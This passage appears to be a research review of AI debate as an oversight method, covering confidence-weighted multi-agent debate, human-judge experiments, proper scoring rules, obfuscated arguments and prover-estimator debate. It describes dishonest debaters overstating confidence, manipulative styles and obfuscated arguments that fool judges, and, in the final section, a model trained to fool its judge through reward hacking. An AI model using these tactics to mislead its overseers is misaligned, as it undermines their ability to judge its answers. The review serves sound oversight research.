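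| GSM8K | 90.8% | 84.7% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8% | 72.7% | 81.0% | 71.8% | 68.8% | 73.4% |
| HellaSwag | 76.2% | 69.8% | 78.2% | 68.6% | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| MMLU | 76.4% | 72.7% | 76.9% | 71.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| GPQA | 33.5% | 33.9% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

Confidence-modulated debate beat ordinary debate in every comparison, by 1 to 8 points. Its advantage over a simple vote was much smaller. On the four sets used in training, that advantage was at most 2 points, and with Llama on HellaSwag there was none. It was larger on the other two sets, reaching 6 points with Llama on GPQA. The debate also uses 25 replies, while the vote uses only five.

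Part of the advantage over ordinary debate comes from training in general. Zhu and colleagues also trained comparison models to produce the best answer after reading the others' replies, but without any reward for confidence. They tested these models in debates that started from the five most different of ten initial answers. When the models trained on confidence started the same way, they were more accurate than the comparison models in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 1.4 points on average. That average estimates what confidence contributed better than the differences from ordinary debate do, but it is uncertain because most of the individual differences are very small.

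### Cooperation and assigned sides

These systems are weak evidence about whether stated confidence would help a human judge, mainly because their models cooperate. In confidence-modulated debate, a copy of the model is rewarded more for giving a wrong answer a low confidence score, and still more for switching to a better answer. A debater assigned to a wrong answer can't switch, and giving it a low score would help the opponent. Cooperative debate therefore lacks the pressure to overstate confidence that produces a Model C, or something worse.

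Much of the benefit also comes from letting debaters change their answers. In the MMLU example, nearly four points of ConfMAD's five-point gain came from better final answers, and only about one came from using confidence to choose between them. When debaters are assigned sides, they don't change their answers, so the judge can gain only from choosing between those answers.

Lin and Hooi compared ConfMAD with four existing debate methods, and the one that assigns sides had the lowest accuracy of the four in five of the eight tests. They blame its requirement that one model oppose the other even when the other is right. GPT-4o mini was both a debater and the moderator who decided the result, so the test shows that forced disagreement can lead models away from a right answer they could have agreed on. It is not good evidence against adversarial debate for oversight, which is meant to help someone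 who doesn't know the answer. In that kind of debate, one side defends a wrong answer by design, which gives the other side something to expose.

In both systems, only models read the stated confidence. ConfMAD instructs its models to attend to the scores, and confidence-modulated debate trains its models over many rounds on questions with known answers. People who judge a debate may have neither such instructions nor such training, and the logic puzzle experiment suggests that they would follow a high score even if it was misleading. Evidence on how people actually judge debates is separate from these results.

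Calibrating confidence scores with an answer key, as ConfMAD does, could in principle be extended to debaters with assigned sides. An organisation could record the confidence a debater states on questions with known answers and use that record to adjust its later scores. This would work only if the debater stated lower confidence when defending a wrong answer. If it states 90% for whichever side it is assigned, and half of those sides are wrong, calibration converts every score to 50% and the judge has to rely on the arguments alone.

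## People judging AI debates

When people judge debates between AI systems, researchers usually ask them how sure they are of their verdict after hearing the arguments. These experiments did not ask the debaters to state their own confidence. There appears to be no published experiment that compares human judges' verdicts on the same debates with and without the debaters' stated confidence. The existing studies still show how well people judge from arguments alone, which is the baseline that stated confidence would have to improve on, and whether judges who feel sure are more likely to be right.

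### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The early experiments gave the debaters a passage that the judge could not see. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that a single turn of argument did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Longer exchanges did better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) used people as the debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models instead, and its human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

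A debater who has the passage can quote the line that settles the question. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the gain probably came from finding evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

### Debate against consultancy

People judging real questions often have an opinion before they hear a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged whether claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers.

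GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then answered again after three rounds in which they could question the speakers. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Correct verdicts, before → after | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
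| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Brier score of the judges' final confidence | 0.231 | 0.335 |

People were 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 for sceptics. The sceptics' advantage may be due to chance, and so may the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13 in an analysis that allows for repeated judgments by the same person).

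In the published breakdown of the consultancy sessions, human judges sided with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge switched about half the time (71 of 140 sessions).

A judge who always said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Judges did worse than this after consultancy and slightly better after a debate, but always saying 70% after a debate would have scored 0.21. Both groups were overconfident, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after consultancy became 20 points more confident on average, compared with 10 points after a debate.

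These comparisons have some weaknesses. Some people gave less than 50% confidence in their own choice between true and false, which makes no sense as a probability and worsens the Brier score if the choice was right. The groups may also have differed a little, since the average numbers of sessions per person imply that all 68 people did consultancy but only about 51 did debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on subjects they knew little about. Some of the researchers had also worked on the earlier experiment on moral dilemmas. The team wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion, black hole images and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger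 flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights were not viable.

Each of the 507 participants did one of five versions of the experiment. They chose the statement they believed, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read or took part in three rounds of argument, and then answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side, in turns of at most 100 words. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

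| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, before → after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58.2% → 67.9% | 57.4% → 73.4% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, in points | 16.9 → 10.3 | 6.2 → 24.6 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |

Consultancy made people 16 points more confident but no more accurate. Many people changed their minds after hearing the consultant, but they switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, as one would expect if people follow a consultant who is wrong half the time. Fewer people changed their minds after a debate, and nearly all of those changes were from wrong to right (p = 0.028 after adjusting for the number of tests).

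The evidence that debate leads to accurate verdicts is weaker. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Its final accuracy was 57.6%, with a standard error of about five points, so it ended only one and a half standard errors above guessing. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is also not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that.

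In both studies, hearing a consultant argue for one side made people surer of wrong answers, even though the consultants stated no percentages. Sun and colleagues had found a similar effect when people saw only a model's answer. If a consultant also said it was 95% sure, the judge's confidence, which is already too high, would probably rise further.

### When one debater argues manipulatively

In these comparisons, the right and wrong sides argued under the same instructions. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave only one side a persuasive style. The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and a judge who had not read the story decided between them. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the real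 culprit.

The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each story, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles. The verbose speaker used more words and added a supporting reason. The jargon speaker used legal or forensic language. The anchoring speaker kept returning to the facts from the start of the debate, and the fourth speaker relied on a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two explanations. The researchers gave each style to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others.

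To measure the effect, they fitted the model

log(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) = α + β · X

where P(A) is the chance that a judge picks the side that speaks first, and X is 1 if that side has the manipulative style, −1 if its opponent has it and 0 if neither does. The shift towards the manipulated side is half the difference between the predicted values of P(A) at X = 1 and X = −1. People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when it had the manipulative style and 49.7% when its opponent did, which makes a shift of 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

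A shift of that size against the truth would cancel the advantage over guessing that debate gave the judges of scientific statements. But the figure comes from manipulations selected for strength, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The styles also differed in more than presentation, since the verbose speaker gave an extra reason. The researchers never gave both sides a manipulative style in the same debate. If debaters learned such styles in training, both would probably use them, and the effects might partly cancel.

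None of the four styles had a significant effect by itself, although the estimates were all similar (7 to 11 points). The 30% of people who correctly identified the manipulated side picked it 48% of the time, while the others picked it 63% of the time.

### Whether confident judges are right

The two 2026 studies had different results on whether judges' own confidence tracked their accuracy. Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts from people who judged debates alone and people who also joined a group discussion. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right, but among the 28% given with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right. Liu and colleagues used a seven-point scale, and 107 of their 369 judges (29%) chose 6 or 7. Fewer than half of these confident judges were right, and accuracy did not differ meaningfully between levels of confidence. More confident judges chose the manipulated side slightly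 more often (p = 0.048).

One reason for the disagreement is that judges in the detective debates did little better than chance. Based on the published figures, they were correct about 52% of the time overall and 51% of the time in the ordinary debates, which involved no manipulation. When almost nobody can tell who is guilty, confident judges can't do much better than the rest. The finding that confident judges were right less than half the time therefore shows only that their confidence carried no useful information, not that it was a sign of error.

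The debates were this hard partly by design. For the innocent suspect, the researchers chose the character whom readers of the original story had most often suspected, and they told both debaters to use only facts from the story. The debaters gave competing readings of true facts, so neither could help the judge by exposing a lie, as debate is meant to allow. A judge who had not read the story also couldn't tell which facts both sides had left out.

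In the scientific debates, a debater defending a false statement often had to deny something that happened. In the published example, one debater claims that the 1970s research had produced no aircraft capable of reliable commercial supersonic flight, and its opponent replies that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A reader who remembers Concorde can tell which debater is right and has good reason to feel sure. The COVID-19 debaters could cite sources, and judges could ask them questions. In the detective study, people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other reasons. That comparison fits the same explanation, though it doesn't prove that attention to physical evidence made people more accurate.

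The studies also make different comparisons. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. compare people's verdicts before and after a debate, and compare debate with consultancy. Liu et al. compare debates with other debates, and did not test consultancy or collect verdicts before the arguments. People could well judge better after a debate than after consultancy and still be open to manipulation in both.

The detective study also reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, and this debater always spoke first in the same two and second in the other two. The design therefore doesn't fully separate speaking order from the truth, although the researchers say it does. Part of the difference may be that the two stories in which this debater spoke first were easier.

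A judge's confidence can also be used to weight their vote. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had judged the same debate, and combined each group's verdicts in two ways. A majority vote took the answer that at least two judges chose. A weighted vote added up the confidence behind each answer, so one judge at 95 could outvote two at 40 and 45. The weights were the confidence that the judges reported after the debate, not the debaters' confidence.

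| | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighting gained two groups out of 72, which is too few to show that it helps. Voting itself added less than it could have. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.613, the accuracy of individual verdicts in the pooled data, this comes to 67%. The actual majority verdict was right 62.5% of the time, probably because people who read the same misleading debate tend to make the same mistake. Adding judges can't correct a mistake that the debate led all of them to make.

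Discussing the debate in groups did not help either. People were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 56% before the debate to 71% by the end.

### A model that is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a hard test, but unlike the assistants people use. When a model is usually right, accepting its answer is a good strategy, and the hard part is noticing when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that their model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each person answered four two-option questions, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When the researchers had asked the model these questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

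Participants first gave the probability that their own answer was right. They then questioned GPT-3.5 freely and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

| | Conversation only | Arguments for both answers, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Average move towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
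| Brier score | 0.329 | 0.376 |

A shift of 1.60 in log-odds takes a person from 50% to 83%, while a shift of 1.07 takes them only to 74%. Reading both arguments therefore made people more reluctant to follow the model. They caught more of its mistakes (p < 0.001, in an unplanned analysis), but the difference in overall accuracy was not significant. Neither group beat the 75% accuracy they would have got by always accepting the model's original answer.

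The arguments also made the final probabilities worse (p = 0.006). These Brier scores aren't comparable with those from the COVID-19 study. A person who is right 69% of the time and always claims certainty scores 0.31 by the usual formula, and people are unlikely to have done worse than that. The researchers may have added the errors for both options, which doubles the score. Either way, the group that read both arguments had the worse score even though it was slightly more accurate. This is probably because the arguments made people doubt the model's right answers as well as its wrong ones, and the right answers were three-quarters of the total.

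Making judges more sceptical may not always help them. Scepticism helps if the model is wrong half the time, as in the debate experiments and Kim's medical questions. With a better model, judges need to doubt particular answers rather than all of them. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer after the model first gave a wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had simply changed its answer. In 40, people had drawn out contradictions or combined what they learned from several lines of questioning. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

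### Testimony and checking

A judge can treat a claim as testimony, believing it because of who made it, or as something to check. The difference seems to matter a great deal when the judge is a language model. Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model (the proposer) solve a problem and defend its solution, while a critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer can verify. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

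They scored the judges by F1, which combines two shares. For wrong solutions, precision P is the share of solutions called wrong that really were wrong, and recall R is the share of wrong solutions that the judge called wrong:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The final score averages this with the same figure for right solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
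|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected almost no more of the right ones. The critics in these pairs were better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tested what the critics said. For example, a critic might name an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked far less after the critic gave its view, reporting the critic's disagreement as one more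 opinion.

Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so the results can't show whether a good critic would help a judge who doesn't check. They also can't show how people would behave. Carro and colleagues also ran their scientific debates with model judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance.

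A critic's stated confidence can help a human judge when the judge can't check the claim directly. Suppose a critic says, "The program fails when the list is empty, and I am 95% sure." If the judge runs the program on an empty list, the result settles the question and the 95% no longer matters. If the judge can't run it, the 95% is useful only if this critic says 95% more often about true claims than about false ones. By itself, a confidence statement is testimony, which the judge can test only against the speaker's record, and most judges don't have that record.

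High confidence therefore encourages the judge to believe an answer, and the experiments on single answers suggest that people do. Low confidence can prompt the judge to check, as it seems to have done when Kim's readers searched the web more often after a hedge. In a debate, it would help the judge choose what to check only if the debater gave its confidence in particular claims. If a debater says it is 99% sure of a date and 60% sure of what follows from it, the judge knows to check the second claim first. The judge can't tell which claim to check from one overall figure, such as "I am 90% sure that my side is right".

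A debater has no incentive to point out its own weak points, but its opponent does, so rebuttal already exposes them without confidence scores. In the programming and logic debates, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect. The judge benefited from one independent opinion that included something to check.

### The missing comparison

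These studies don't show whether a judge who hears both sides would benefit from the debaters' stated confidence. The AI judges in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment never saw the debaters' bets, and only models received the scores in ConfMAD. In the medical experiments and logic puzzles, people saw the confidence in one answer at a time.

The ConfMAD results give some reason to expect little from unadjusted confidence scores. When only one of the two models had the right answer, siding with the more confident model would have picked it just 51% of the time, while people judging from arguments alone were right 58% of the time about science and 70% about COVID-19. The comparison is rough because the questions and models were different. The ConfMAD models were also stating confidence in answers they had chosen themselves. Nobody knows whether a model assigned to a wrong answer would state less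 confidence in it than its opponent states in the right one.

Stated percentages could also change how confident the judge is without changing the verdict. Arguments alone had this effect in consultancy, and percentages had a similar effect in Sun's experiment. If two debaters each claim 90% confidence in opposing answers, the claims might cancel out, or the judge might take them as a sign that both debaters know the subject well.

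Even the study of manipulative styles did not test confident wording. Liu and colleagues told the models to keep the speaker's level of certainty unchanged when they rewrote the arguments, so the 8.6 points do not include any gain from sounding surer than an opponent.

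## Scoring debaters on the probabilities they state

In an ordinary debate, a debater gains nothing by stating an accurate probability, because only the judge's verdict counts. Researchers at OpenAI met this problem in 2019 and 2020 while looking for debate rules under which honest debaters reliably win. They used people as debaters and chose tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a target for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

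Free-form debates missed that target, mostly because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The researchers therefore had each debater support an answer with a few short claims. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, which the debaters supported with narrower claims, and so on until the judge had only a small point to decide. The debater who won that point won the debate.

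### Why the exaggerated probability wins

This rule fails when the honest answer is uncertain. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge learns whether the claim is true and picks the better answer, the dishonest debater wins whenever it is true, which is 98% of the time. Training debaters to win would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

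Their remedy is to pay debaters by a proper scoring rule and train them to maximise their average score instead of their number of wins. With the logarithmic score, the two debaters get:

| | Says 98% | Says 99.99% | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true (98% of cases) | −0.020 | −0.0001 | −0.020 |
| Claim is false (2% of cases) | −3.912 | −9.210 | 5.298 |
| Average | −0.098 | −0.184 | 0.086 |

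The average lead is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two statements, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

0.98 · log(0.98 / 0.9999) + 0.02 · log(0.02 / 0.0001) = 0.086

The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones. The Brier score also favours the honest debater, but by only 0.0004.

The honest debater still has the lower score in 98 debates out of 100. The honest debater takes the lead only when scores are added up across debates, because one false claim outweighs more than 200 true ones. Over 100 unrelated debates of this kind, the honest debater has an 87% chance of finishing ahead, which is the chance that at least one of the claims is false.

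### Claims that depend on one another

A separate probability for each claim can still misrepresent what a debater knows. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater has good reason to trust that answer and concludes that A and B can't both be true, but doesn't know which is false. If the honest debater gives each a 50% probability, a judge who multiplies the two will conclude that the dishonest argument has a 25% chance of being sound.

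Barnes and Christiano solve this by conditioning, which means that each probability assumes the earlier claims are true. The honest debater gives A 50%, then gives B 0% on the assumption that A is true:

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A) = 0.5 · 0 = 0

The judge can now see that the honest debater rejects the argument as a whole while remaining unsure about its parts.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

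Conditioning lets the honest debater report that an argument fails, but the debate still has to move to a single claim. The dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument that must contain a mistake, without knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They found that such arguments were possible for every physics question they studied.

They also show how to build one in formal logic. A debater wants to defend F, which is false, and picks three unrelated statements, A, B and C, each with a 50% chance of being true. The argument for F is that A is true and that A implies F. The debater supports each of these two steps with two further claims:

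1. B implies A.
2. If B implies A, then A is true.
3. C implies that A implies F.
4. If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

Claims 1 and 2 together establish A, and claims 3 and 4 establish that A implies F. The reasoning is valid, so at least one of the four claims must be false. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, which settles which claim fails in each case:

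| A | B | C | The one false claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1 | 25% |
| False | False | Either | 2 | 25% |
| True | Either | True | 3 | 25% |
| True | Either | False | 4 | 25% |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. An honest debater who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true can say only that each claim has a 75% chance of being true. If the debater instead gives each claim's probability assuming the earlier claims are true, the figures become 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%. Their product is zero, which correctly makes the whole argument worthless. But if the debate moves to one of the four claims, that claim will be true three times out of four.

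The debater can split each claim again in the same way. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false, so a judge who checks a claim at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

A sound argument with 1,024 steps can look the same to a judge as one with a mistake. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that the sound argument has a mistake somewhere and gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, while the honest debater gives each step 100%. Whichever step the judge checks will be true, so the scoring rule favours the honest debater by only 0.001 nats. In two honest arguments from the physics debates, the debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most four percentage points, and Barnes and Christiano note that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

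An honest debater could reply that a flaw in the sound argument would be easy to spot, so failing to find one is evidence that there is none. This reply works only if the judge believes that a flaw would be easy to spot. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts may know this from long experience, which they can't break down into steps for a lay person. They think people are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write down an argument that would justify that confidence to someone else.

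### Prover-estimator debate

A later protocol asks the debater with doubts only for probabilities, without requiring it to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrected a version they had first published in 2025. One model, the prover, answers a question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, doesn't argue at all. The debate runs as follows:

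1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. This also fixes a probability for each subclaim by itself.
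4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of splits, d, the judge decides whether the current claim is true.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The payoffs depend on a number ρ, which describes how sensitive the prover's argument is to errors in its subclaims, and on r = 1/ρ. The prover first gains r^(d+1) if its answer matches a random yes-or-no draw weighted by the estimator's opening probability. If that probability is 80%, the draw is "yes" 80% of the time.

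Each split then brings a consistency payoff:

r^k · s · (m − p)

Here p is the probability that the estimator gave the current claim earlier, and s is 1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The protocol draws one combination of subclaims from the estimator's new probabilities, and m is 1 if that combination makes the current claim true and 0 if not. The exponent k counts down from d to 1, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each time. At the end, the payoff is

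s · (v − p)

where v is 1 if the judge accepts the last claim and 0 if not. To gain, the prover has to identify the direction of a real error in the estimator's probabilities.

The logic example shows what happens to an obfuscated argument. For brevity, suppose the prover splits F into all four claims at once, so d = 1. The right value of ρ is 4 for an argument that needs all four claims, as the next part explains, so r = 1/4. Assume the judge can settle any one of the claims correctly.

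The prover says that F is true. The estimator gives F 0%, so the prover gets no opening payoff. The estimator then says that exactly one of the four claims is false, with a 25% chance for each. Every combination that the protocol can draw makes F false, in agreement with the opening 0%, so the consistency payoff is zero too. Each claim now stands at 75%. If the prover picks one and calls its probability too low, its average payoff from the judge's verdict is

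0.75 · (1 − 0.75) + 0.25 · (0 − 0.75) = 0

Calling it too high also scores zero on average. The estimator therefore loses nothing on average, even though it hasn't located the flaw, while a prover that truthfully said F was false would have received 1/16.

The rules must also protect a prover with a sound argument from an estimator that states probabilities that are too low. Suppose G is true and rests on four true claims, all of them necessary, but the estimator gives G 0%. If it then accepts the four claims as true, it loses 1/4 on the consistency check. If it stays consistent by giving each claim 75%, the prover challenges one of those probabilities as too low, the judge accepts the claim, and the estimator again loses 1/4. An honest estimator would have lost only the opening 1/16.

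In a single debate, the obfuscated argument for F and the sound argument for G can look identical. Both end with a claim at 75%, and three times out of four the judge accepts the claim for F as well. The prover gains 1/4 in those cases and loses 3/4 in the fourth. The payoffs distinguish the two arguments only on average, so they can guide training, but a judge can't use them to decide which conclusion to accept in a given debate.

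### What the guarantees require

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about these payoffs, called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can win. If it can answer every subclaim that comes up in its argument, and the argument is stable, it receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can gain. For every prover there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to

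(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that more computation by the estimator can shrink. In the example with ρ = 4 and one split, an honest prover that is always right averages at least 0.0625, while one that is right on 90% of questions averages at most 0.056 plus η. It therefore pays the prover to be right.

The proof allows the estimator an amount of computation proportional to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover must keep its splits small. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists, not that ordinary training would find one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly finding a way the prover could tell the estimates from the truth and correcting the estimates, but each correction requires knowing the truth.

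Stability is the condition that limits which arguments an honest prover can use. An argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. An argument that needs all of its q subclaims has ρ = q, because the errors can fall on different subclaims in different cases. That is why ρ was 4 above. Arguments from a majority of the evidence are more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. With twelve studies, eight are in favour, and two of those eight must be wrong before the majority disappears. That requires each supporting study to have at least a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4, compared with 12 if the conclusion needed every study.

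The difference grows with the length of the debate. After three splits, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and about 1/21,000 if ρ is 12. The smaller this payoff is, the more debates training needs before honesty makes a visible difference. For arguments in which every step is necessary, the protocol is then hardly better than checking steps at random.

The mistake in the original proof also came from the definition of stability. The 2025 version measured changes in conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error. In the example of G, an estimator that wrongly treats one of the four claims as false is off by only 25 points on each claim, but its conditional probabilities are 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%, so the last is off by 100 points. A measure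 based on conditional probabilities can therefore make a fragile argument look stable.

An unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest prover, because soundness holds without stability, but the protocol may reject true conclusions. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes praises the theory but doubts that it changes much about obfuscated arguments in practice. The difficulty she originally raised was how to distinguish sound arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Irving agrees with her. In the post, Brown-Cohen and Irving state that stable arguments exist wherever there is enough independent evidence, but they leave open how often there is enough and whether people can tell that two pieces of evidence are independent.

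### Paying debaters to predict the judge

All these scores depend on someone eventually learning the truth. In a debate, the final verdict comes from a judge who can be wrong. A proper scoring rule then rewards debaters for forecasting the verdict, as an honest bet on winning does, and the probability of the verdict can differ from the probability that the claim is true. If the claim has a 98% chance of being true and the judge is right 90% of the time, a debater scores best on average by stating 88.4%. Honestly stating 98% scores 0.113 nats worse on average, which is a larger penalty than the one for exaggerating to 99.99% when the truth settles the score.

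A developer could correct for such errors if the judge were equally accurate on every claim, since 88.4% would then always correspond to 98%. Systematic bias is harder to correct. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asks what happens if people find unpleasant claims improbable. Suppose the question is whether a treatment is harmful, and the true answer is yes. The prover falsely answers no and reduces the question to one subclaim, that patients who took the treatment died more often. The judge accepts this true but unwelcome claim only 30% of the time.

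The estimator now has no good option. If it gives 95% throughout, the prover calls the last figure too high and gains 0.65 on average. If it gives 95% at first and 30% later, it fails the consistency check. If it gives 30% from the start, the opening payoff goes to the false answer 70% of the time. Geoffrey Irving replies that systematic human error can break the method and calls this a big issue. The remedy would have to include protocols that tolerate some kinds of error.

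A debater can also raise its score by influencing the judge. If the judge will accept a claim with probability v, a debater that states v has an expected Brier penalty of v(1 − v). When v is 60%, the penalty is 0.24. If the debater can raise v to 95% with forceful language, the penalty falls to about 0.05, even though the claim is no more likely to be true. Proper scoring rules encourage honesty in weather forecasters partly because forecasters can't change the weather. Prover-estimator debate limits this problem by letting the estimator state only probabilities, but the prover still words the claims that the judge sees.

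### Training debaters against a judge

Training experiments can test whether debaters learn to influence the judge. An early attempt to train models to debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first success. Both projects assigned the debaters their answers. In more recent experiments, one model works out its own answer and a second copy of the model criticises that answer.

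Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition mathematics problems with known answers. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, argued against it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solution eight times. If six verdicts were in favour, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

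Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, which is known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but another round of debate made up for this.

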